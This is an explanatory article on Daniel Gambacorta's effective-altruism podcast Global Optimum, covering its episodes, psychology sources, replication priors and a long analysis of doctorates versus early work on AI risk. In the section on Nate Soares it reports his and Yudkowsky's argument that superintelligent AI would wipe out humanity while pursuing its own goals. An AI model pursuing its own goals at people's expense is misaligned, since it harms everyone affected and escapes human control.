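# Global Optimum, Daniel Gambacorta's podcast on effective altruism

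## The podcast, its host and its episodes

Daniel Gambacorta's *Global Optimum* is a podcast that draws on research in psychology and decision-making to offer what he describes as "insights, advice, and stories designed to help make you a more effective altruist". Gambacorta, a psychologist, released twenty numbered episodes, the last on 10 December 2019. The title comes from mathematics, where a global optimum is the best of all possible solutions, while a local optimum is only better than the options close to it.

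Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. *Interlude 2*, Neel Nanda's blog post about his appearance on another podcast, describes it as "figuring out how to improve the world as effectively as possible" and then doing it. Part of that work is cause prioritisation, or comparing problems such as global poverty and risk from AI to decide which deserve more money and work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including an existential catastrophe.

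AI has only a small place in the show. Nineteen of the twenty episodes have publicly listed notes, and none of the nineteen has AI as its stated subject. The term "AI" appears only once in the notes, in the title of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which Gambacorta lists as a reference for an episode on learning. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Gambacorta cites at least six of Yudkowsky's writings across five episodes, mostly ones about reasoning, status and morals. The show comes closer to discussing AI risk in a segment on Nate Soares, who later ran the same institute, and in an episode on graduate school that cites research on when to start work on future risks.

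### Twenty episodes and a long silence

The oldest episode listed on TuneIn is number 2, "Modularity Insights for Charisma and Creativity", which Gambacorta released on 18 September 2018. There was also a first episode, since My Podcast Data's *Global Optimum* page, built from the show's feed, gives a total of 21 items, which fits twenty episodes and one later announcement. The directories that list the other nineteen episodes give no title, date or description for the first, so it is unknown whether it touched on AI. Gambacorta released an episode every second Tuesday that autumn, so the first came out on 4 September 2018 if he had already started that schedule. Judging by the second episode's title, the first may have introduced modularity, the idea that the mind consists of many specialised parts, but that is a guess.

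The fortnightly schedule lasted until the end of November 2018. Gambacorta then announced that he would take December off and return in January, but he came back on 5 February 2019. He released four episodes by 9 April, released none for the next fourteen weeks, and released the remaining nine between July and December.

Seven weeks before the twentieth episode, in one called "How to Make Mistakes, Fail, and Give Up", Gambacorta cited an article on how many podcasts had "podfaded", podcasters' word for petering out. The notes to the twentieth episode contain no farewell, but he then posted nothing to the feed for almost four years. On 27 November 2023 he added a 48-second announcement of a new podcast. That announcement is the latest item in the feed.

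### Format and segments

The nineteen listed episodes run from just under 27 minutes to just over 55, and average 40. The episode notes list no guests. The style is informal, with little padding. The notes on the show's own site, *Global Optimum* (2019), and in the directories give a handful of questions, followed by a link to a full transcript and the references.

Those references are unusually full for a podcast. The second episode on the personality of effective altruists has twenty, nearly all of them journal articles, while the second on social status has three. Gambacorta cites peer-reviewed psychology, essays from rationalist blogs, career guides from 80,000 Hours (which advises people on high-impact careers), news stories, Wikipedia pages and tools such as the flashcard program Anki.

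He sorts the references under the names of segments. Apply Psychology is the staple. It appears in fourteen of the nineteen episodes and takes the research on one topic, often with practical tips attached. Unapplied Rationality appears in two, both about explanations that people accept too easily. The other names turn up once each in the listed notes:

- Did It Replicate? is a quiz in which listeners guess which psychology findings held up when other researchers repeated the work.
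- Story Time, in the same episode as the quiz, is the "effective altruist origin story" and has two posts by Soares as its references.
- Career Frontier covers graduate school.
- Be a Free EA covers how altruistic a person should be.

Gambacorta may have planned these as regular features and found that he had more to say under Apply Psychology. Every listed episode also has a recommendation, under the heading Check This Rec. Most are books or other podcasts, but the rest include lecture courses, a documentary about obedience and a physics paper on why there is something rather than nothing. In five of the nineteen episodes he recommends work on human evolution, and in two more he recommends the geneticist Robert Plomin on how DNA shapes people.

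### What the episodes cover

| Subject | Episodes | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, bad explanations and research | 3–4: Why Are We Biased? I–II; 5: How to Evaluate Research & EA Origin Story; 6–7: Explanations That Are Often Wrong I–II | October–November 2018 |
| Creativity, learning and failure | 2: Modularity Insights for Charisma and Creativity; 9: How to Be More Creative; 16: How to Learn Better; 17: How to Make Mistakes, Fail, and Give Up | September 2018; February and October 2019 |
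| Careers | 8: Should You Go to Graduate School? | February 2019 |
| Values and commitment | 10–11: Value Drift & How to Not Be Evil I–II; 15: How Altruistic Should You Be? | March, April and September 2019 |
| Personality | 12: Personality Psychology; 13–14: The Personality of Effective Altruists I–II | July–August 2019 |
| Social status | 18–20: Social Status: The Key to the Matrix I–III | November–December 2019 |

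Although the podcast is about effective altruism, much of it is general psychology. Only six of the nineteen episodes (5, 11, 13, 14, 15 and 18) mention effective altruism or its followers in their list of questions. The rest benefit altruists indirectly, since someone who reasons better, learns faster or has better ideas should also do more good.

The two episodes on bias are typical of the general kind. Gambacorta calls it "unsatisfactory" to say that people hold false beliefs in order to feel good, and he cites research that gives evolutionary explanations instead. One of these is error management theory, from the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss. It holds that when a judgement can go wrong in two ways, and one mistake has usually been more harmful than the other, natural selection will favour minds that lean towards the less harmful mistake, even if they make more mistakes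 overall. Haselton and Buss apply this to men who see more sexual interest in women than the women report. On their account, missing a sexual opportunity was worse for male ancestors than seeing interest that wasn't there.

Gambacorta also cites Leda Cosmides's experiments with the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Most people fail when the rule is abstract, but they do far better when the task is to catch someone who takes a benefit without meeting the condition for it. Cosmides argues that evolution equipped people to spot cheats rather than to do logic in general. Her work is presumably the basis for the line in the episode notes about "how to make people much better at logic problems". Gambacorta does not simply side with the evolutionary psychologists, since according to the same notes he also gives examples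 of both evolutionary and social psychologists explaining bias "the wrong way".

The episodes on creativity cover practice, drugs, mental illness and electrical brain stimulation. Their references include *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, in which the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman draw on their work on search algorithms to argue that aiming directly at an ambitious goal is often a poor way to reach it.

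Episodes 12 to 14 are about personality, including that of the show's own audience, effective altruists. Episode 12 covers how psychologists describe personality, how it changes with age, and what genes and parents contribute. Episode 13 is about whether effective altruists are especially prone to anxiety and depression, whether they score high on autistic-like traits, and whether people with those traits show fewer biases. One of the studies in its references, by George Farmer, Simon Baron-Cohen and William Skylark, found that people with autism spectrum conditions make more consistent choices. Episode 14 covers empathy and utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. It also discusses the fact that the movement is mostly male and that its members disproportionately study and work in science and technology.

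The last three episodes are about social status. In the first, Gambacorta asks whether effective altruists are too focused on credentials, whether academic journals are overrated as a place to publish, whether a person can get more done alone than by founding an organisation, and what the movement gained and lost as it "professionalized". In the second, he asks why high status reduces creativity and discusses a study of how winning the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, affects the winner's output. The third covers self-esteem, "humblebragging" and power posing, which is adopting an expansive posture to feel more confident.

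### How far the notes show what Gambacorta thinks

Gambacorta's show notes, the published summaries of his episodes, are good evidence of what he raised, when, and which works he wanted listeners to know about. They are much weaker evidence of his conclusions, because the arguments are in the audio and the transcripts.

Sometimes he does give the answer, as in "Does eating chocolate make you more likely to win the Nobel Prize? (No.)". Other lines assume a position, such as "Why the Myers-Briggs is wrong, yet popular", about the personality test, or "Why empathy is bad for morality". He probably means the line about empathy more or less as written, and not as a teaser that the episode qualifies, because he had recommended Paul Bloom's book *Against Empathy* ten months earlier. But many of the lines are plain questions, which don't show what he concluded. When he asks whether effective altruists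 are too focused on credentials, he may well suspect that they are, but he may have decided by the end of the episode that they aren't.

Gambacorta also doesn't necessarily endorse the works he lists as references. In an episode about explanations that are often wrong, he lists Daryl Bem's 2011 paper, which reported evidence that people can sense future events, alongside the question of how a paper on psychic powers got into a top journal. The context makes clear that he isn't endorsing the paper. It gives much less indication of his view of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. He evidently thought the book worth citing in an episode on how to learn, but that doesn't mean he shares Yudkowsky's views on AI.

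The lack of any mention of AI in the notes is also weak evidence, because each set summarizes an episode in six to eight lines and could easily omit a few minutes on AI. It would be fair to conclude that Gambacorta did not make AI a main topic in these nineteen episodes, but not that he thought it unimportant.

### The host

Georgia Southern University's page *Daniel Gambacorta, Ph.D* describes a lecturer whose teaching interests are research methods, statistics and social psychology. He received a BA in psychology from SUNY New Paltz in 2009, with minors in sociology and evolutionary studies, and an MA (2011) and a PhD (2015) from New Mexico State University. The page, last updated in December 2023, does not mention the podcast. However, his name, his field and his stated interest in the psychology of altruism, in particular the efforts of effective altruists "to maximize their positive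 impact on the world", seem more than enough to identify him as the host. The page gives no start date for his post, so he may not have held it while he was making the show.

Gambacorta's Georgia Southern University profile lists his research subjects as emotion, social status, the philosophy of science and the evolution of human behaviour, which overlap heavily with the podcast's topics. When he discusses status or how to judge a study, he is close to his own field. Nothing in the profile suggests similar training in AI, economics or the moral philosophy behind the episode on how much to give.

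### Reception and successor

*Global Optimum* found a small audience that liked it. It has a score of 5 out of 5 from 18 ratings on Apple Podcasts. On Rephonic, which pools ratings from several platforms, it has the same score from 29 ratings, along with one short review from a listener who enjoyed "a solid dose to help counteract selfishness". It has 29 subscribers and 658 plays on the podcast app Castbox. With so few ratings, the perfect score mostly means that the people who rated the show were fans.

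In 2019 organisations such as 80,000 Hours, the Future of Life Institute and The Life You Can Save, a charity founded by the philosopher Peter Singer, produced many of the podcasts explicitly about effective altruism. Gambacorta's was the project of one psychologist. According to Rephonic, its audience overlaps with those of the 80,000 Hours and Future of Life Institute podcasts, which both cover risk from AI at length, so many of his listeners could have heard about the subject elsewhere. The show had a brief, unexplained revival in June 2025, when it reached number 44 in Apple's German chart for social science podcasts before falling to number 95 three days later, according to My Podcast Data.

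By then Gambacorta was well into his second podcast, *The Scientific Worldview*, which he had announced in 2023. He hosts it with Atanah Shannon, a behaviour interventionist, and they made 44 episodes between 2023 and 2025, more than twice as many as *Global Optimum* had. They describe it, without mentioning effective altruism or AI, as an exploration of "the big questions in science and philosophy", such as what consciousness is, whether people have free will, and whether we are living in a simulation.

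## Career choice and when to start work on AI risk

In "Should You Go to Graduate School?" (5 February 2019), Gambacorta discusses whether to do a doctorate and how to get through one. The episode notes list eight questions and ten references. Five of the references are from 80,000 Hours, and another is a paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt on when to work on existential risks, with AI as its main example. Timing matters when choosing whether to do a doctorate, because the degree is only worthwhile if the student has enough time left to use it.

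### The odds in graduate school

The notes link to data on doctoral completion rates but don't name the source. The best-known American figures of the period come from the Council of Graduate Schools, which found in 2008 that about 57% of doctoral students finished within ten years. The share was 64% in engineering and 49% in the humanities.

Gambacorta lists choosing a programme and getting an academic post as separate questions, but another of his references suggests they are nearly the same. Aaron Clauset, Samuel Arbesman and Daniel Larremore (2015) traced where nearly 19,000 academics in computer science, business and history had trained. A quarter of the universities had produced between 71% and 86% of the tenure-track faculty, depending on the field. Some of that gap must come from prestigious programmes admitting stronger students, so the figures don't show how much a given student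 would gain by attending one. Still, someone who wants a professorship and whose only offer is from a low-ranked department should probably think hard before accepting.

Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach (2012), also in the references, surveyed doctoral students in the sciences at leading American universities and found that academic careers appealed less to those further along, even though their advisers encouraged such careers. Altruistic motives can also fade during a long training, a problem Gambacorta discusses in his episodes on value drift.

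In the notes, Gambacorta promises to explain why someone once advised him not to get A's in his classes, and why listeners might want to follow the same advice. His reason is presumably the usual one, that universities hire researchers for their research, so the hours it takes to turn a B into an A are better spent on a paper. If so, the advice suits doctoral students much better than undergraduates, who may need the A's to get into a programme.

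He also promises advice on how to avoid "being corrupted by the academic incentive structure". Academics advance by publishing, and the easiest topics to publish on are often not the ones that would do the most good. A student who picks safe topics for six years, planning to switch to important ones later, may keep picking safe ones out of habit. The last question is about the curse of knowledge, the difficulty experts have imagining what it is like not to know what they know.

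### Cotton-Barratt's case for preparing for early AI

Cotton-Barratt wrote *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He asks how people working on AI safety should divide their effort between scenarios in which roughly human-level general AI arrives within 20 years, by 2035, and scenarios in which it arrives in the 50 years after that.

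He starts from three premises: nobody knows when AI will arrive, extra work on a problem tends to help less when others have already done a lot, and more people will work on AI safety in the future than do now. If AI comes early, a researcher in 2015 is therefore one of only a few who will have worked on the problem in time, rather than one of a great many if it comes late. Nobody can add more early researchers retroactively. So an hour spent on the early scenario could be worth more than an hour spent on the late one, even though the early scenario is less likely.

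To see whether it is, he compares the value v of a little extra work on the soon problem (S) and the later problem (L):

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing each problem, and n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, which is probably higher for the near future because people can foresee it better. The total work that each problem will have received by the time someone needs the solution is r. The formula divides by r because Cotton-Barratt assumes that, for a problem of unknown difficulty, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work. An extra unit of work then raises that chance in proportion to 1/r, so a researcher-year added to 100 others does ten times as much good as one added to 1,000.

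He collected estimates from researchers at his institute. Their median ratios were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which multiply to about 3.3. On those numbers, extra work on the soon problem is about three times as valuable. But the estimates varied widely. The ratio for total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, which alone changes the product from about 0.5 to about 10.

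Cotton-Barratt supplies the best objection himself, which is that the formula leaves out the effect of today's work on tomorrow's. Early research attracts money, students and attention. In a second model he assumes that the total work on each problem grows exponentially, so that someone who increases it by 1% today has still increased it by 1% when AI arrives, whenever that is. With logarithmic returns, 1% more work is worth the same whether the total is large or small, so the late scenario's larger workforce no longer counts against it. The comparison becomes:

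v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

where h is the work done on each problem so far. The median estimate for the second term was 3, which gives 0.66 and makes work on the later problem half again as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thinks that the truth lies somewhere between the models. He concludes that the two kinds of work have similar value, and that there is a weak case for doing more on early scenarios than people were doing in 2015. He also concedes that the assumption of logarithmic returns does a lot of work in both models.

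This conclusion seems appropriately modest. The paper's more lasting contribution is to show why the fact that AI will probably come later isn't enough reason to prepare only for that case.

### A doctorate or an early start

Cotton-Barratt doesn't discuss doctorates, but his argument also applies to them. The following example uses invented numbers, which are neither his nor Gambacorta's. Suppose that someone who starts work on AI safety now produces one unit of useful work a year. If they do a doctorate first, they produce nothing for six years and two units a year afterwards.

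| Useful years remaining | Total output, starting now | Total output, doctorate first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 30 | 48 |
| Average, if 10 and 30 are equally likely | 20 | 28 |

The doctorate is the better choice only if more than 12 useful years remain. If 10 and 30 years are equally likely, it yields 8 more units of work on average, with 2 fewer in the 10-year case and 18 more in the 30-year case. The two choices would be equally good only if a unit of work counted nine times as much in the 10-year case as in the 30-year case.

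The Oxford medians give a ratio of 10 for total work and 1.5 for relevance, which together make a unit of work 15 times as valuable if AI comes soon. With equal odds of AI coming soon or later, that would be enough to favour starting now, since the threshold is nine. But the Oxford researchers put the odds at 0.22 to 1, which raises the threshold to about 41 and makes the doctorate the better choice. The decision therefore depends heavily on timelines.

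It also depends on how productive the person is during and after the doctorate. If the doctorate raises output by only half, the break-even point moves from 12 years to 18. If it doubles output and the student does useful research at half speed while studying, the break-even point falls to 9.

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming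 that it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, was 2047.

Twelve years from late 2026 is late 2038, close to the experts' 25% date. If useful work ended when AGI arrived, the doctorate in the example would have roughly a one-in-five chance (25% of 80%) of leaving too little time. The real chance is probably higher, because AI could take over much of a safety researcher's work well before it could beat professionals in *every* such occupation.

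The panel may also be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Its median forecasts were that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success would be one that takes a human expert between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. One benchmark is weak evidence about 2050, but progress on this one was faster than the panel expected.

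These dates also change Cotton-Barratt's calculation. Interpolating between the experts' 2039 and 2050 figures puts about 40% of the probability in the 20 years from 2026, which raises his ratio from 0.22 to about 0.7. If his other estimates still held, even the growth model would now favour work on early AI, by about two to one. They probably don't all hold, because far more people work on AI safety now than in 2015, many of them on present-day systems, so the early scenario is less neglected.

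### 80,000 Hours' advice, then and now

The survey of organisational leaders that Gambacorta cites is presumably 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), the latest edition when he released the episode. It covers 37 people, most of whom answered in June 2018. Respondents could pick up to six kinds of talent that effective altruism as a whole would need more of over the next five years, and 19 chose technical expertise in machine learning and AI. Only government and policy expertise (23) and operations (21) were chosen more often. Nobody chose philosophers, which 80,000 Hours attributed to a surplus of philosophy graduates in the movement.

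Eighteen of the leaders also estimated how much Open Philanthropy, a large funder, should be willing to pay to add someone to the community who could get a job in technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The median answer was $2.5 million, compared with $1.43 million for someone who could get a job in AI strategy research and $950,000 for a policy researcher on catastrophic biological risks.

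For someone weighing six years of training, the most relevant question was about delay. The median respondent would have swapped one good hire now for two equally good hires two years later. 80,000 Hours warned readers against changing their career plans because of these answers. Some respondents found the question confusing, most had little time to think, and a manager with a vacancy will naturally want it filled soon. Compounding the two-year answer over six years gives a ratio of eight to one, which would mean that a doctorate that only doubled a person's output was far from worth the delay. But this figure is even less reliable, because nobody asked the leaders about six years. At most, the answers suggest that they thought delay would lose a lot of value.

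80,000 Hours itself was fairly positive about graduate school at the time. In November 2017 it published a post that is very likely the "pros and cons" piece in Gambacorta's references. The post's title begins "Why you should consider applying for grad school" and also includes a warning about the drawbacks. 80,000 Hours was already publicising other routes too, with a November 2018 interview on "the fast path" into machine learning engineering.

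Since then the emphasis has moved from doctorates to AI. In 2025, 80,000 Hours had 13 items in its archive on PhDs, the newest from March 2023, while five AI-focused paths headed its list of career reviews. It had not necessarily turned against doctorates, and may well discuss them in its guides to AI careers. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts, 80,000 Hours judged that progress would probably be slower than the leaders of AI companies expect, "but maybe only by a few years". People who accept that judgment have reason to be wary of a six-year degree.

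80,000 Hours' general career advice now assumes fast AI progress. Its April 2025 compilation, *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work*, includes 20 minutes of Michael Webb on planning a career while AI is developing rapidly. In another episode, co-founder Benjamin Todd explains why 80,000 Hours is updating its career advice for "the strangest time in history". In *Your goal isn't really to get a job*, a personal post from December 2025, 80,000 Hours adviser Matt Beard recommends getting good at something and becoming known for it rather than chasing job titles early on. A doctorate can serve both aims, as can a year of public work that people in the field notice.

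The demand for skills has changed less than one might expect. Operations and management topped the 2018 survey when leaders' answers for their own organisations were included. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an analysis of three years of AI safety vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board, reports a similar result for leadership posts: employers most wanted management combined with operations, strategy or policy, and cared little about research and technical skills. Research skills mattered in other jobs, often alongside software engineering, information security or policy. The experts interviewed for *Scaling organisations making AI go well career review* also named people who can manage staff and build organisations as a significant bottleneck, and few people go to graduate school to learn those skills.

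### How Nate Soares came to AI risk

In the episode of 30 October 2018, Gambacorta had already told the story of someone who took another route. This "effective altruist origin story" draws on Nate Soares's 2014 blog post *On saving the world*.

Soares first wanted to change government. At about 14 he learned how the American system works and thought it "an arbitrary, clunky monstrosity". He expected a teenager's improvements to backfire, so his first idea was a way to test many reforms in parallel and keep those that worked. He went on to look for an ideal social system, or at least one that would keep improving itself. He decided not to pursue mathematics because he thought he would need charisma and political connections instead. He went to college in Washington, D.C., where he studied economics and computer science. After three start-ups he became a software engineer at Google, and in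 the evenings he worked on a book about reforming government and a website about clear thinking.

While researching the website, Soares kept coming across Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. He began reading them to think better, not knowing that their author had an agenda of his own. The idea of an intelligence explosion persuaded him. In this scenario, AI systems improve themselves, or build better successors, faster and faster until they far surpass humans. Soares already believed that society handles hard problems badly and that little can constrain a strong intelligence. He had vaguely assumed that an AI would arrive at good values, but he quickly gave that up because he didn't think objective values existed.

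He writes that the idea itself shook him less than what it revealed about his own reasoning. In nearly ten years of trying to save the world, he had never asked whether better social systems were the best way to do it, and he had never thought of existential risk. He knew that Yudkowsky's writing had biased him towards its conclusion, so he spent many months reading and starting again from the beginning. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI.

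Soares then taught himself logic and decision theory from textbooks, which he found "joyfully easy" compared with persuading the world of strange ideas. In the comments on *On saving the world*, he calls a MIRI workshop that December "something of a trial run". If the mathematics had been beyond him, he would have donated to AI safety and gone back to reform. He proved able to do it, and by June 2015 he was MIRI's executive director. In 2025, by then its president, he published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. As he explains in Bateman and Soares (2025), *Will AI Kill Us All?*, they argue that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing its own goals.

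For someone considering a doctorate, the trial run is the most useful part of the story. Soares spent months rather than six years finding out whether he could do the work, and he had a fallback if he couldn't. His story doesn't show that a doctorate is unnecessary in general. He was an unusually able student with savings and a programming career behind him, MIRI was small and cared little for credentials, and stories like his leave out the people whose trial runs went badly. Long training also looks worse on his timelines than on the panel's. Soares told Jon Bateman that superintelligence could come within the year or take ten years, but probably won't take 20.

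### Credentials, journals and working alone

On 12 November 2019, Gambacorta returned to how to enter a field in the first part of "Social Status: The Key to the Matrix". In his LessWrong post about the episode, he calls the desire for status "a fundamental human motive" and says he uses research on it to analyse trends within effective altruism. In asking about credentials, journals and working alone, he is also asking how much of what ambitious altruists do is for impact and how much is for show.

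One of Gambacorta's references helps explain why people might collect too many credentials. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) found that about half of their respondents would rather have half the real income, provided that it was more than other people had. Credentials work similarly, since a doctorate stands out less when every applicant has one. The 2018 leaders said that hiring decisions would most often depend on general mental ability, good judgement and fit with the team, but employers with little time may use a degree as a sign of those qualities.

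*Global Optimum*'s notes on whether academic journals are overrated cite an Effective Altruism Forum comment that estimates how many people read different writings by effective altruists and rationalists. Gambacorta may have used it to argue that a forum post can find more readers than a journal article. A journal article still counts for more with universities and governments. But someone who expects AI soon has less time to wait for peer review, and Soares got MIRI's attention without it.

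It is harder to judge whether a person can get more done alone than by starting an organisation. A researcher working alone avoids the hiring and managing that AI safety organisations evidently struggle with, but has no colleagues to notice mistakes. Soares describes years of declaring his political designs perfect, then later finding a fatal flaw.

Status may affect which risks people prepare for. Cotton-Barratt suspected that researchers avoid early-AI scenarios partly because they "hate being wrong and looking silly". If early AI has a 1% chance of happening, someone who spends 20 years preparing for it has a 99% chance of seeming to have wasted that time. A doctorate carries much less of that risk because it looks respectable whenever AI arrives.

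## Judging research, predictions and one's own chances

In autumn 2018, Gambacorta made several episodes about errors of judgement. Some of these errors, such as avoiding a topic for fear of looking silly, persist because they bring some social benefit.

### Why a mind might mislead itself

In *Modularity Insights for Charisma and Creativity*, Gambacorta offers "a framework for overcoming bias" and applies it to the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take) and confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes). None of the episode's listed references is mainly about modularity. The best known is Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which recommends looking up how long similar projects took before planning one's own.

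The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the idea of mental modules famous in 1983. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), the most important feature of Fodor's modules is that they can't draw on what the rest of the mind knows. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Fodor thought that perception and language worked this way, but not reasoning. Evolutionary psychologists loosened his definition and extended it to reasoning and decisions.

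Robert Kurzban, whose book *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* is a reference for the second bias episode, uses modularity to explain self-deception. If parts of the mind don't share all their information, one part can track the truth while the part that deals with other people holds a more flattering version. Kurzban compares the second part to a press secretary, who can deny something more convincingly if they don't know about it. Someone who sincerely believes a breakup was the other person's fault will probably win more sympathy than someone who is lying about it. Kurzban was still discussing the social benefits of false beliefs in 2025, when Italia interviewed him for the magazine Quillette in *The Modular Mind*.

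Another of the episode's references challenges this theory. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) pooled studies of lie detection and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If listeners are that easy to fool, a liar gains little by fooling themselves first. Kurzban's side can answer that most of these experiments involve strangers and trivial lies, while our ancestors lied to people who knew them well. That may be right, but it is much harder to test.

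Error management theory, from the first bias episode, doesn't need modules at all. Suppose that a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M. Responding is worthwhile whenever the probability p of a real threat or opportunity satisfies

p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 10%, and a sensible policy can produce mostly false alarms. But this only justifies biased *behaviour*, since a man could correctly put the chance that a woman is interested at 10% and still ask her out. Carin Perilloux and Kurzban (2015), also in the references, raise a different doubt. They suggest that women may understate their interest, which would make men's estimates less wrong than they look. Gambacorta words his question carefully, asking why men see more than women "say they intend".

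### Four cards and a cassava root

The best evidence these episodes give for specialised reasoning comes from Leda Cosmides's versions of the Wason task. In the abstract version, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test this rule, people need to turn over D and 7, because only a D paired with another number would break it. Typically fewer than a quarter of people get this right, and many choose D and 3.

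Cosmides (1989) gave people a rule from an invented culture: a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In the story, the tattoo shows that a man is married, and cassava is an aphrodisiac reserved for married men. About three-quarters now chose correctly, checking the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. They had never seen the rule before, so familiarity can't explain their success.

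She then reversed the rule to say that if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava. The correct answer was now to check the tattooed man and the man who wasn't eating cassava, but most people chose the same two men as before, the ones who might be cheating. The reversal is the cleverest part of the work because it separates looking for cheats from being good at logic.

Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto (1995) objected that people pick the cards that the wording makes relevant. By changing the wording and context, they got many people to solve versions that had nothing to do with cheating. If they are right, the task measures how people interpret sentences and is poor evidence for a cheat-detecting module. Gambacorta cites a reply by Cosmides and two colleagues but not the objection, so his references cover only one side of the dispute.

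Some researchers sympathetic to evolutionary psychology would now drop the word "module". Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the long dispute over whether the whole mind is modular confuses different levels of analysis. Kurzban's account of self-deception still requires some barrier between what a person knows and what they say. But the practical advice, such as looking up how long earlier projects took, is useful whatever the structure of the mind.

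### From a replication rate to a prior

In "How to Evaluate Research", Gambacorta asks what prior a listener should have that a finding will replicate. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the specific evidence for it.

His main source is the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project, in which 270 researchers tried to reproduce 100 findings published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. Two of the researchers described the project in Social Science Space. The teams used the original materials where they could, consulted the original authors, and chose samples large enough to give an average 92% chance of detecting an effect of the reported size. Of the 97 studies that had originally found a statistically significant effect, 35 (36%) did so again when repeated. The average effect was half as large as in the originals. About 25% of the social psychology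 findings were reproduced, compared with about 50% in cognitive psychology.

Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2016) replied that some of the replications differed too much from the originals to be fair tests, so 36% may be too low. Later work hasn't raised the figure by much. Replication Index, a blog that checks the credibility of psychological research, gives a replication rate of 43% for 222 significant findings, some from other social sciences, in two large projects.

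A 36% replication rate does not mean that 36% of the findings are true, because a replication can miss a real effect or, occasionally, "confirm" a false one. If t is the share of true findings and w is the chance that a replication detects a true effect, then the replication rate is

R = t × w + (1 − t) × 0.025

The last number is the chance that a nonexistent effect reaches significance in the original direction at the usual threshold. Setting R to 0.36 and solving for t gives the prior for a typical finding, and Bayes' rule then shows how far one replication should move it:

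| Chance of detecting a true effect | Prior that the finding is true | After a failed replication | After a successful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 37% | 5% | 96% |
| 60% | 58% | 36% | 97% |

The second row is probably closer to the truth, since the original studies exaggerated their effects and smaller effects are harder to detect. On those numbers, one failed replication is a reason for doubt but not conclusive, while one successful replication is very strong evidence that the effect is real.

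The prior also varies with the kind of study. In the 2015 project, 63% of results with an original p-value below 0.001 replicated, compared with 2 of 11 with p-values above 0.04, and surprising findings did worse than unsurprising ones. So a counterintuitive result from social psychology that only just reached significance should probably get a prior of one in five or lower. People can often judge this without a formula. When researchers repeated studies from 21 social science papers in *Nature* and *Science*, 13 replicated. According to Putanumonit's *The Scent of Bad Psychology* (2018), other researchers identified almost all of them in advance, both by betting and in an unpaid survey. That post came out seven weeks before Gambacorta's quiz.

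Gambacorta also asks about incentives. In a 2015 post on his blog, The NESS, the neurologist Steven Novella blames "perverse incentives" for too many exploratory studies and too few replications. He also complains that many people accept a single study if it supports what they want to believe.

The episode's discussion of the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with another, matters more to altruists. In laboratories, people give away more than a quarter of the money on average. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) had a stranger hand casino chips to people at Las Vegas bus stops and suggest that they could share them with someone nearby. None of the people who didn't know they were in an experiment gave any away. Much of the generosity in laboratories may come from knowing that a researcher is watching.

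### How the show's own sources have held up

Several of the show's psychological sources have been called into question, mostly by failed replications or reanalysis rather than retraction. Gambacorta was clearly already sceptical of some of them.

- Travis Carter, Melissa Ferguson and Ran Hassin (2011) reported that seeing an American flag once moved people towards Republican views for up to eight months. Gambacorta cites it next to a 36-sample replication project that found no such effect. In 2020 Carter and colleagues reported that the effect had shrunk over the years to roughly zero.
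- Daryl Bem's experiments on sensing the future failed in several replications, including a large one in 2023 designed together with both believers and sceptics.
- Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* has a chapter on priming, the idea that small cues change behaviour without people noticing. In 2017 he admitted that he had put too much trust in small studies.
- Jean Twenge blames smartphones for a rise in teenage loneliness and depression. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. The dispute continues.
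- Lisa Shu, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman (2011) found that people who cheat become more lenient about cheating and forget moral rules. Journals have since retracted four other papers that Gino co-authored, over evidence of manipulated data, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies any misconduct.

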